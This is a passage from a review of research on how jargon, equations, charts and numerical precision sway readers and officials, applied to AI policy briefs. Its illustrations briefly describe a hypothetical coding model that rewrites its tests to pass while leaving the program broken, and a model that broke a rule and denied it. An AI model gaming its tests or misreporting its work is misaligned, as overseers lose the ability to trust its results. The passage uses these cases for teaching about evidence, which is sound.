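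Two remedies reduced the effect. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. The question asked for a step that only the complete version contained, such as how the chemicals in candle smoke change the way cells replicate. Jargon raised the ratings of circular explanations by about 0.96 points before the question and about 0.55 after it. In the other experiment, 512 people tried to explain the phenomena themselves, and the increase from jargon fell from about 1.09 points to 0.54. An aide could try either remedy on a brief, but it would probably remove only about half of the effect.

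People who had read jargon also expected to explain the matter better than people who had read plain text, but became less confident once they tried. Only 22% of their written explanations kept any of the technical terms. Another 421 people then rated the explanations without seeing the original texts. Explanations that kept jargon scored 0.92 points higher for quality than those based on plain text, while those that dropped it did not score reliably higher. An empty term could therefore pass from a brief into an aide's memo and impress the legislator who reads it. However, people who remembered the terms may also have written better explanations in other ways, which might account for some of the difference.

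All the participants were lay readers recruited online, and they rated explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon might also make up for weak evidence. That possibility matters most for AI policy, but they did not test it. They also expect sceptical or better-informed readers to react differently, because the effect probably depends on readers assuming that the terms are legitimate and relevant. Jargon in these experiments also made people more inclined to consult an expert, which is sensible when they cannot judge a claim themselves.

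It is uncertain whether that inclination holds at work. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) reports an experiment in which jargon made employees less inclined to seek or share information. An aide who reacts the same way may not ask what a term means.

Evidence from real decisions is scarce. David Markowitz analyzed nearly 20,000 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, according to an article reproduced in Davidson College's *Jargon in Science*. Proposals whose abstracts contained fewer common words tended to receive more money. But specialists rather than policymakers review these proposals, and stronger or more expensive projects may require rarer words to describe.

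### A worked example from AI

Suppose that a policy brief contains this sentence:

> The model may pursue unintended goals because of mesa-optimisation.

Researchers use the term "mesa-optimisation" when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may not be the goal its developers had in mind. Suppose a briefing says that a model may pursue unintended goals "because of mesa-optimisation". A specialist will connect the term with a whole argument, but an aide who has never seen it learns only that the model may pursue unintended goals and that the cause has a technical name. If the briefing had said "because training can give it goals that nobody intended", she would probably have noticed that the sentence explains very little.

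A complete version states each causal step:

> Developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever leads to a pass. The model might learn to aim for working programs or for passed tests, and both earn the same reward during training. Later, the model gets permission to edit the tests. If it has learned to aim for passed tests, it may rewrite them and leave the program broken.

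If Cruz and Lombrozo's results apply to AI, adding the term "mesa-optimisation" would make the circular sentence more satisfying but not the complete version, and replacing some of the complete version's steps with the term would make it less satisfying. A reader could test both versions by asking why training doesn't remove the unintended goal. The complete version explains that the unintended goal earns the same reward as the intended one. The circular sentence doesn't explain this, and adding the term helps only readers who already know what it means.

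Even the complete version only describes how a failure could happen. A reader may find it convincing because every step is easy to follow, but it isn't evidence that any model behaves this way. To judge the risk, an official would need to know how often a real model rewrote the tests when it had permission, and whether it did so for some other reason, such as wrongly identifying an error in them.

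### Equations

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. He asked 200 American online workers with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the job prospects of former prisoners. He picked one abstract at random and added a sentence that described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols referred to nothing in either abstract.

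On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The intervals below are calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
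| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) says that the equation in this experiment impressed people with medical degrees, but Eriksson's summary says that they did not show the effect. The experiment included only 16 such people, too few to rule out either no effect or one as large as in the humanities and social sciences.

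Experience with research did not obviously protect people from the effect, which was at least as large among those who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred. Eriksson suspects that the difference between fields comes from mathematical training, but he did not measure mathematical skill. If he is right, an official with a degree in politics or history would be more susceptible than one with a degree in engineering.

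The experiment addresses the question of evidence more directly than most, because participants judged the quality of research and not how satisfying an explanation felt. But the added sentence included both an equation and a statement that the researchers had developed a mathematical model, so some participants may have given credit for what looked like extra work. A version with the statement but no equation would have separated the two effects. Both abstracts also came from well-cited papers in good journals, so the results do not show whether an equation can make people rate poor research more highly.

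### Charts

*Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that even a trivial chart could persuade. According to Aner Tal's account in The Jury Expert, 61 online participants read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%, and some also saw a bar chart of these two figures. Of the 29 people who saw the chart, 28 (97%) said that the drug would reduce illness, compared with 21 of the 31 (68%) who did not see it. In a second experiment, with 56 students, a chart raised ratings of the drug's effectiveness from 4.66 to 5.75 on a nine-point scale. Tal and Wansink argued that the chart added no information and worked only because people associate charts with science.

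Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, suspected that the chart had helped people understand the numbers. They repeated the experiments four times, with 623 participants in total, and added a test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would otherwise have caught a cold and estimated how many would still catch one after taking the drug. For a drop from 87% to 47%, the best answer is 11, because 47/87 of 20 is about 10.8.

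None of the four experiments showed a persuasive effect. In the first, 87% of those who saw the chart said the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who did not. In the fourth, which used American participants from the same website as Tal and Wansink's first experiment, the chart made people believe in the drug less. Together, the four experiments suggest that the chart slightly improved understanding and slightly reduced persuasion.

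The chart improved understanding most clearly in the first experiment, where it cut the average error by about a third. The text in that experiment gave all its figures in words ("eighty seven"). In the other three experiments, the version without a chart repeated the figures as numerals, and the chart made no clear difference. Some of the chart's benefit may therefore have come from showing digits to people who had seen only words.

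Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain why their results differed from the originals. They suggest that the chart in their fourth experiment, which had a bar labelled "Control", may have reminded people that the figures came from a clinical trial and deserved some caution. They also argue that future experiments meant to show that a chart biases people must show that it does not help them understand the data. A chart in an AI brief could justifiably raise an official's confidence in a claim by helping her see how large a difference is.

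Dragicevic and Jansen's replications covered only plain, accurate bar charts. A designer can also choose which outcome to chart. In a reply to Tal, a maker of courtroom graphics proposed showing the people who stayed healthy, whose share rose from 13% to 53%, so that a lawyer could call them "300% healthier". Dragicevic and Jansen also did not repeat Tal and Wansink's third experiment, in which 57 shoppers read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who saw its chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, and the others expected about four. That result was only just statistically significant, and a sample of 57 is weak support for any general claim about formulas.

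### Whether plain text makes readers overconfident

Plain wording may carry its own risk, which researchers call the easiness effect. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe an earlier experiment in which lay readers saw arguments about medical questions, written either with many technical terms or in familiar words. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement and were less interested in asking an expert. Because the questions were equally complex in both versions, these readers lacked the expertise to justify their added confidence.

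This is nearly the opposite of the gain that Cruz and Lombrozo found for circular explanations, and it would cause officials a different problem. A legislator who reads a clear page about how a model might deceive its supervisors may decide she can now judge the risk herself, and may not ask whether other specialists accept the account.

Several later studies have found the same pattern, including *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, an experiment with animated video summaries of research. According to idw, a German science news service, viewers also understood the simpler videos better, so in this case greater confidence came with some learning.

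In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and asked how far they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overestimate their ability to judge or make the author seem less expert. It did make the author seem more honest and well-meaning.

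Ease of reading and scientific style can also vary separately. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, in *Ideally Easy and Scientific*, had 1,467 lay readers judge short research summaries that were easy or hard to read and more or less scientific in style. A more scientific style raised trust in both the text and its author, while ease of reading did not affect trust in either. An author can therefore replace terms that readers don't know and still keep the scientific style that raises trust.

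## Numbers in place of words, and exact numbers

An author who puts a figure on a claim makes up to three separate choices. For example, in describing the AI model that broke a rule and denied it in 13 of 40 tries, the author could write that it did this "often", "in about a third of tries", "in 32.5% of tries", or "in 32.5% of tries, with a true rate probably between 20% and 48%". Changing "often" to "about a third" replaces a word with a number. Changing that to "32.5%" makes the number more exact, and adding the range (a 95% confidence interval) shows how uncertain the rate is after only 40 tries. Readers respond differently to each of these changes, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

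### Numbers beside words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels for a holiday. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had a rating of 5, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had a rating of 3. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Of those who saw numeric ratings, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numeric prices.

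Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation, the tendency to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute appears as a number. People chose the same hotel more or less often depending on which of its attributes was given as a number, so the effect is not a general preference for claims with numbers in them.

A further experiment compared descriptions that mixed words and numbers with descriptions that kept to one format. Two thousand people decided which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the firm, and the other had chances of 80% and 90%. Participants who saw words also had a key that translated them into numbers ("almost certain" meant 95%, for example), so every version contained the same information.

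| Format | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement in numbers, retention in words | 44.2% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Retention in numbers, advancement in words | 21.8% |

People's responses did not differ reliably between the two consistent formats, but both mixed formats shifted responses away from those, so the distortion came from mixing formats.

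In the experiment closest to policy, 2,000 people imagined voting on how to spend part of a city's budget. They chose between two parks. One scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other scored the reverse. Participants saw one kind of score as numbers and the other as bar charts. The park with the higher benefit score won 84.1% of votes when the benefit scores were shown as numbers and 75.0% when the efficiency scores were.

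Other participants saw the same scores as fractions that are harder to compare, with 51/68 in place of 75/100 and 23/92 in place of 25/100. The advantage of numbers then disappeared. The higher-benefit park won 72.7% of votes when benefit was numeric and 78.4% when efficiency was numeric. Chang and colleagues conclude that people give numbers extra weight partly because they find them easy to compare.

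*Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* reports a repetition with 1,000 people in which easy numbers had a larger effect. The scores were 90 and 75, the bar charts had marks at every ten points, and participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the scenario. The higher-benefit park won 85.6% of votes when benefit was shown as a number and 58.0% when efficiency was shown as a number. The short delay and clearer chart evidently did not prevent the effect.

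The effect also doesn't depend on comparing two options side by side. When people considered only Hotel Luxe, 72.4% would book it if its rating was given as a number, and 40.2% if its price was. This matters for officials because they often judge one proposal at a time.

Being good with numbers offers no obvious protection against this effect. In one study, a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults chose which of two charities would receive a real dollar. People who felt more comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, but scores on a short test of numerical skill made no detectable difference. Eriksson's meaningless equation, by contrast, did not impress people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. A committee economist might recognize that an equation is meaningless and still give too much weight to the one cost in a brief that has a figure beside it.

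The bias can also cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores on a math game and on a game about angles. The math score predicted trivia performance better, but participants gave it less weight when only the angles score was numeric, and they earned 6% less as a result.

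Suppose a bill would require safety tests for large AI models. An industry brief might say that the tests "would cost developers $40 million a year and make dangerous releases much less likely". Quantification fixation would lead readers to give the cost too much weight. A supporter could write instead that the tests "would cut dangerous releases from ten a decade to four, at moderate cost", and the same bias would then favour the bill. Costs are usually easier to count than the harm an AI system might do, so the bias may often work against people who warn of AI risk.

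These experiments measured choices rather than beliefs, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether people also find numeric information more trustworthy. Almost all the choices were hypothetical, and none of the participants was deciding as an official.

### Numeric probabilities and national security officials

The main evidence from officials comes from national security. American intelligence analysts usually express probabilities in phrases such as "likely", and one reason they give is that a number would imply more rigour than the judgement deserves. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" thesis. They turned it into three hypotheses about people who read a probability as a number instead of a phrase:

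1. They support proposed actions more, because the risks seem better understood.
2. They react more strongly in both directions, so that good prospects look better and bad ones worse.
3. They are less willing to wait for more information, because what they have already seems reliable.

Friedman and colleagues recruited 3,017 online respondents and 407 national security professionals from two advanced military education programmes. Of the professionals, 62% were American lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. The others were foreign officers and civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

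In the experiment on readers, 208 of the officials and 1,458 online respondents considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid to local forces. Each scenario had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. In the neutral hostage scenario, analysts thought it "likely" (or 65% probable) that the hostages were at a compound in Syria and "very likely" (or 80%) that special forces could rescue them alive if they were there. Respondents rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

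The table shows how numbers changed average support. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.

| Version | Online respondents | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −0.39 | −0.10* |
| Neutral | −0.75 | −0.39* |
| Optimistic | −0.16* | −0.04* |
| All | −0.45 | −0.10* |

The first hypothesis failed because numbers did not increase support in any version and clearly reduced it among online respondents. The second hypothesis required numbers to raise support in the optimistic version and lower it most in the pessimistic one, but they did neither, and support fell most in the neutral version. The third also failed, because people who saw numbers were keener to gather more information.

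Another 199 officials read only the neutral hostage scenario. Average support for the rescue was 5.33 with phrases and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11, respectively. In the first group of officials, numbers reliably reduced support only in this scenario, by 0.92 points. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes from one scenario, though the effect appeared in two separate groups, and there is broader evidence that numbers do not make officials bolder.

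Some of the caution may have come from the particular numbers used. Friedman and colleagues replaced each phrase with a figure near the middle of its band on a seven-step scale, so "unlikely" became 35%. Ordinary readers often take "unlikely" to mean a much lower probability. A review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues cite, puts typical readings at about 16% for "unlikely", 69% for "likely" and 85% for "very likely".

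With those readings, the phrases describe a safer mission. The chance of finding and rescuing the hostages is 0.69 × 0.85, or 59%, compared with 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, in the numeric version. The chance of harming civilians is 16% instead of 35%. Respondents saw a diagram with the seven phrases in order, which may have brought their readings closer to the numbers. But anyone who kept to the usual meaning of "unlikely" had good reason to support the rescue more than someone given the numbers.

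This would also help to reconcile the study with Chang and colleagues' work. In their promotion experiment, participants had a key that gave each phrase an exact value, and they chose much the same way whether everything was in words or in numbers. Friedman and colleagues also used one format throughout each scenario, so no risk or benefit had the advantage of being the only one with a number. Quantification fixation therefore makes no prediction about their experiment. It would apply to a memo that gave the chance of success as 80% and described the danger to civilians as "limited", but they did not test that kind of memo.

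The scenarios are a limited test of illusions of rigour for two reasons. Their probabilities were round figures such as 65% and 80%, so the experiment did not test exact ones such as 64.3%. Every hostage scenario also stressed that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, and readers might be more confident in a brief without that warning.

### When people produce the numbers themselves

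Friedman and colleagues did find harm from numbers, but among the people who estimated the probabilities. In their other experiment, 208 officials and 1,561 online respondents judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from the seven phrases. The researchers converted the answers to a common scale and gave each a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Higher scores are worse. Giving a false statement a probability of 80% scores 0.64, and giving it 95% scores 0.90.

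Officials who used numbers scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and online respondents who used numbers scored 11% worse, because of overconfidence. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from an even chance when they used numbers and 19 points when they used phrases. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap in scores. Without the worst quarter of each sample, the gap fell to 5% among officials and 3% online, and the better half of each sample showed no reliable gap.

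Part of this result may come from the scoring. "Remote" covered everything from 0 to 14%, and some respondents may have avoided the phrase because it sounded too extreme. When the researchers used Mosteller and Youtz's typical readings instead, the gap shrank to 6% among officials and 4% online. They suspect that training could correct the bias, since an hour of instruction in estimating probabilities has reduced overconfidence among foreign policy forecasters.

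For AI policy, this means that some of the risk comes from the author of a brief rather than its reader. A specialist who would have written "quite likely" may write "90%" when an editor asks for a figure. If that figure is too high, a reader who responds sensibly to it will still end up too confident.

### Exact figures as a sign of knowledge

Giving an exact number can make a speaker seem more knowledgeable. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed people answers to factual questions, some round ("2,600 miles") and some exact ("2,611 miles"). According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants judged those who gave exact answers to be more confident. In a second study, 163 people guessed the prices of goods in a game, with suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from an audience. When they chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred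 those who had made more exact suggestions.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that the same forecast seemed more reliable when it was stated in a finer unit. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks" and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely finishing dates on a calendar. The average gap between those dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

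Their explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect one another to give as much detail as they can support and no more. On this view, a friend who says she will arrive "in 115 minutes" implies that she has checked. Speakers who give an exact number similarly imply that they have good evidence for it.

If that is right, the effect should vanish when the speaker could not have such knowledge or might be lying. Zhang and Schwarz tested both cases. In a study of the first, 128 people read that a new car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the forecast came from the company's chief research officer, those who read "2 years" expected a delay of 17.6 months, and those who read "104 weeks" expected 9.6 months. When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the unit made no reliable difference. In a study of the second, 65 people read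 a power company's promise to restore electricity within "4 days" or "96 hours". The unit affected their predictions if the company had a record of being trustworthy, but not if it had falsified its accounts. These samples were small, and some of the differences in the car study could be due to chance.

The source of a number also mattered in a later experiment by Zhang and Schwarz (2013). They gave each of 112 people one of two selling prices for a DVD drive, $29.75 or $30, and asked what retailers paid for it. The exact price influenced estimates more than the round one when the retailer had quoted the price, but not when a computer program had calculated it as an average. People expect a program to produce decimals whether or not that precision is justified.

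Readers are therefore partly justified in treating exactness as a sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that more exact estimates tended to be more accurate, and that exactness gave information beyond people's stated confidence. Exactness becomes misleading when someone uses exact figures without the knowledge that usually accompanies them.

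People can also read too much into exact numbers. *Analysts' EPS Forecasts* describes an experiment that varied how exact forecasts of companies' earnings per share were and how uncertain the conditions behind them were. This is close to the two-by-two design that would separate presentation from evidence. Participants rated round forecasts as more reliable when uncertainty was low, but uncertainty made no difference to their ratings of exact forecasts. If officials responded the same way to AI forecasts, they might not ask what an exact forecast is based on.

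Experts may react differently to exact numbers. Loschelder and colleagues (2016) found that in negotiations over goods such as houses, jewellery and cars, more exact opening prices had more influence on amateurs' counteroffers, but very exact ones backfired with experts, who took them as a sign of incompetence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports a similar difference in how people judge confidence. People who did poorly on a test of reflective thinking took a highly confident forecaster to be more expert, while more reflective people tended to see incompetence, unless the situation allowed certainty.

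These results don't settle how a legislator would react to "32.5%". Most legislators aren't experts in testing AI, so they would count as amateurs. But many have long experience of lobbyists and may distrust a source before they see its figure. If so, Zhang and Schwarz's results suggest that the figure's exactness would do little to persuade them.

### False precision

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than its evidence allows. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans can use it to create an illusion of expertise. An author can also be falsely precise by accident, because a calculator shows as many digits as fit on its screen.

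Suppose that five specialists guess the probability that AI will cause some specified disaster by 2040, and that their guesses are 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 15% and 40%. Leave aside whether such guesses mean anything. A brief adds them up, divides by five and reports that "experts put the risk at 12.7%". The arithmetic is correct, but no specialist guessed within two percentage points of that figure. The result also depends heavily on how the author combines the guesses:

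| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 12.7% |
| Mean without the highest guess | 5.9% |
| Mean without the lowest guess | 15.6% |
| Median (the middle guess) | 5% |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 6.0% |

If the most worried specialist had said 35% instead of 40%, the mean would have dropped by a whole point, to 11.7%. Guesses made in steps of five points are too coarse to support a mean reported to a tenth of a point.

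Rounding the average from 12.7% to "about 13%" removes the decimal, but the reader still doesn't know that one estimate was forty times another, or that three of the five were at or below 5%. "Five specialists gave estimates of 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 15% and 40%" would be more informative and hardly longer.

Rounding also loses information. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a forecaster who guesses a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan but may prefer to write "10%" or "pretty unlikely" so as not to seem overconfident. The post argues that she should keep the 12% and state separately how resilient it is, meaning how much she expects it to change as she learns more. Rounding mixes the best estimate with how firm it is, and readers can't always tell whether a round number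 is an approximation.

The mean of the five guesses, 12.7%, would fall to 10.8% if a sixth specialist said 1% and rise to 17.3% if the sixth said 40%. An author could report the mean and add that one more opinion from within the same range could move it by several points. But readers may remember the figure and ignore the warning, much as the students with nothing at stake in Darke and colleagues' experiment ignored the size of the poll.

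Whether a figure is falsely precise also depends on what it describes. "32.5% of 40 tries" is an exact and true record of what happened, but 32.5% is much too exact as an estimate of how often the model would break the rule and deny it in future, since the true rate could easily be 25% or 40%.

### Ranges and trust

Many experts leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000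 people. Some participants also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average ratings across the three topics.

| Presentation | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
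| With a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, as it should, but it had no reliable effect on trust in the number and none on trust in its source. The verbal warning reduced trust in both. This isn't necessarily a bias against words, because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of one per cent or fifty, and a careful reader could reasonably trust such a number less.

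Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. This range was proportionally far wider than the one for unemployment, but it lowered trust in the number only slightly and did not affect trust in the source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found similarly small effects for forecasts of future deaths. This finding is relevant to AI because most of the disputed figures about it concern the future. Kerr and colleagues also cite a conflicting study, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

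An average effect near zero may hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, reports that in earlier studies of environmental health risks, between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of the reverse. An official who reacts like the smaller group might trust an author less for giving an honest range.

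Trust matters for policy mainly if it changes what people do. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 people earned money for accurate predictions, mostly about sport. After making their own prediction, participants saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football match, while others were also told there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the studies of sport, people chose the advice over their own prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The effect went in the same direction in all but one of the 12, though it was not always statistically reliable.

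The gain from giving a range did not detectably depend on the quality of the advice. In one study of 1,205 people, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants sound predictions of baseball hits and others predictions with random errors added. Everyone had first seen how the same kind of advice had performed in 15 earlier games, but the range did not help the sound advice detectably more than the flawed advice. This is one of the few tests of whether a technical feature persuades regardless of the quality behind it, and it suggests that a range does, though the effect is small. However, the range also gave people a reason to reconsider if their own guess fell outside it.

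Readers seem to respond to the presence of a range more than to its width. In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure and made matching changes to the verbal warning. Neither change affected how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because few knew the normal margin of error for unemployment figures. An official who reads that a model fails in "20% to 48%" of cases may likewise not know whether that range is unusually wide for a safety test.

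The smaller margins raised trust slightly compared with the original ones, and *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, also concludes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. An author who wants to look both open and authoritative therefore has a motive to report a narrower range than the evidence supports. This is also false precision, and it is harder to notice than an unjustified decimal place because the author appears to have admitted the uncertainty.

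## How policymakers weigh the quality of evidence

Most of the experiments on wording used lay readers, while research on officials has usually tested whether they can tell strong evidence from weak. Those results help show how far presentation could sway officials, because they can recognize a poor study behind an impressive account only if they look at how it was done.

### Large effects and weak methods

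Officials may sincerely say that rigour matters to them but ignore it when they make decisions. A conjoint experiment therefore infers what people value from their choices. Participants choose between two options, such as two programmes, each described by a list of attributes, such as how many people it was tested on. A computer sets every attribute at random, so programmes tested on 5,000 people are otherwise similar, on average, to those tested on 20. If participants choose the programmes with larger tests more often, the size of the test is the reason.

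*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment with 1,713 American local officials. Each official imagined working for a fictional city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The official then saw four tables, each comparing two programmes on 15 attributes, and for each table said which programme, if either, to recommend. The results below are in percentage points.

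| Change in the programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Works with the city's existing processes | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
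| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (not statistically reliable) |

Officials gave the size of a programme's effect more than three times as much weight as anything else, and they gave almost no weight to the method behind it. A large effect counted about the same whether it came from a focus group, which is a guided discussion with people who took part in the programme, or from a randomised experiment. A randomised experiment chooses participants by lot and compares them with similar people who were not chosen, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the programme.

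Officials also rated programmes with large effects 0.33 standard deviations higher for internal validity (how well a study's design supports its conclusion about cause and effect) than programmes with no effect. That would put a typical rating for a large effect above about 63% of the ratings for no effect. For external validity (how far a result would hold elsewhere), the difference was 0.17 standard deviations. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others, and suggest that it may explain why effect size had so much influence.

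The officials' inference is partly defensible. When studies have the same number of participants, a large difference is less likely to be due to chance than a small one. But a large difference doesn't make a focus group a better way to measure evictions.

The experiment also tested the effect of presentation directly. In the housing scenario, the city's eviction rate was 6% and the standard deviation between cities was 3 percentage points. Some tables gave a large effect as a fall of half a standard deviation, and others gave the same fall as 1.5 percentage points or as 25% of the original rate. Programmes with large effects were over 10 percentage points more likely to win a recommendation when the table gave a percentage change than when it used either of the other formats. All the officials had the figures they needed to convert between formats. Switching to a percentage change therefore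 added about three times as much support as increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000, even though the switch left the evidence unchanged.

This is good evidence that presentation sways officials, but it doesn't show that technical presentation is more persuasive. Standard deviations are the most technical of the three formats, yet officials responded better to percentage changes, which were familiar and produced the largest number.

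The sample limits what these results can show. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 local government employees, and only 0.7% took part. More than 70% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. About 43 participants (2.5%) were elected, while nearly 39% were frontline workers or other staff, so the results apply more to people who run programmes than to people who vote on them. Officials who volunteer for a survey about research may care more about research than their colleagues do, which would make their indifference to methods more striking.

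In pilot tests, people made much the same choices with fewer than 10 attributes in the table as with more than 20. This is evidence against the explanation that 15 attributes simply overwhelmed people and drove them to the most obvious number.

Another possibility is that officials didn't know which methods were better. The housing table described the randomised experiment as a comparison of randomly selected renters with similar renters who were not selected, but it didn't add that this is stronger evidence than a discussion. Officials with more research experience did seem to give more weight to the method, but almost none of these differences remained statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number they had tested.

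American law directs education agencies to use programmes backed by evidence, and federal guidelines place experiments in the top tier. For *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (2021), Nakajima asked state and local education officials which of two charter school studies would be more useful for a decision in their own district. Some studies compared pupils who had won a lottery for places with those who had lost, and others were observational, without random selection. The officials should have known the federal ranking, but they too had no preference between these designs. They did prefer studies with more pupils, more sites and a setting like their own.

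*Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?* (Keeble, 2026) is a more focused trial, due to run until March 2027. According to the registration, Keeble plans to show up to 250 policymakers four summaries of evidence that text-message reminders led to faster discharge times in healthcare. The summaries rely on either a correlation or random assignment, and the evidence comes from either the official's own country or a similar one. The officials will rate how convincing each summary is and how willing they would be to rely on it.

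### Officials who did respond to strong evidence

Bergan, Amakoh and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (Good Authority, 2025). They recruited 232 elected local US officials, including mayors, council members, county commissioners and school board members. Each read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground self-defence laws, and focused deterrence, a strategy for reducing crime. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

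*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) offers some support for this. According to Nakajima's summary, it found that American elected officials listened to experts even on controversial subjects such as needle exchanges, rent control and bans on genetically modified organisms.

Several differences in design could explain why the officials in Bergan's study seemed to respond to quality and those in the conjoint experiment did not. One is that Bergan's team used real sources, so their strong and weak messages differed in form as well as in evidence. The strong message on cash assistance cited scholarly reviews of American programmes, which found no association between the assistance and people working less. The weak one cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. An official who trusts professors more than local reporters would respond the same way as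 one who compared sample sizes. The result could even be evidence that scientific presentation persuades officials, since the strong messages had more of it.

Bergan's team also changed several marks of quality at once, while Spohn's team changed them one by one. If the separate gains in the conjoint experiment added up, a significant result from a randomised experiment on 5,000 people would have a 9.6-point advantage over an insignificant result from a focus group of 20. That advantage is noticeable, but only about a third of the gain from a large effect.

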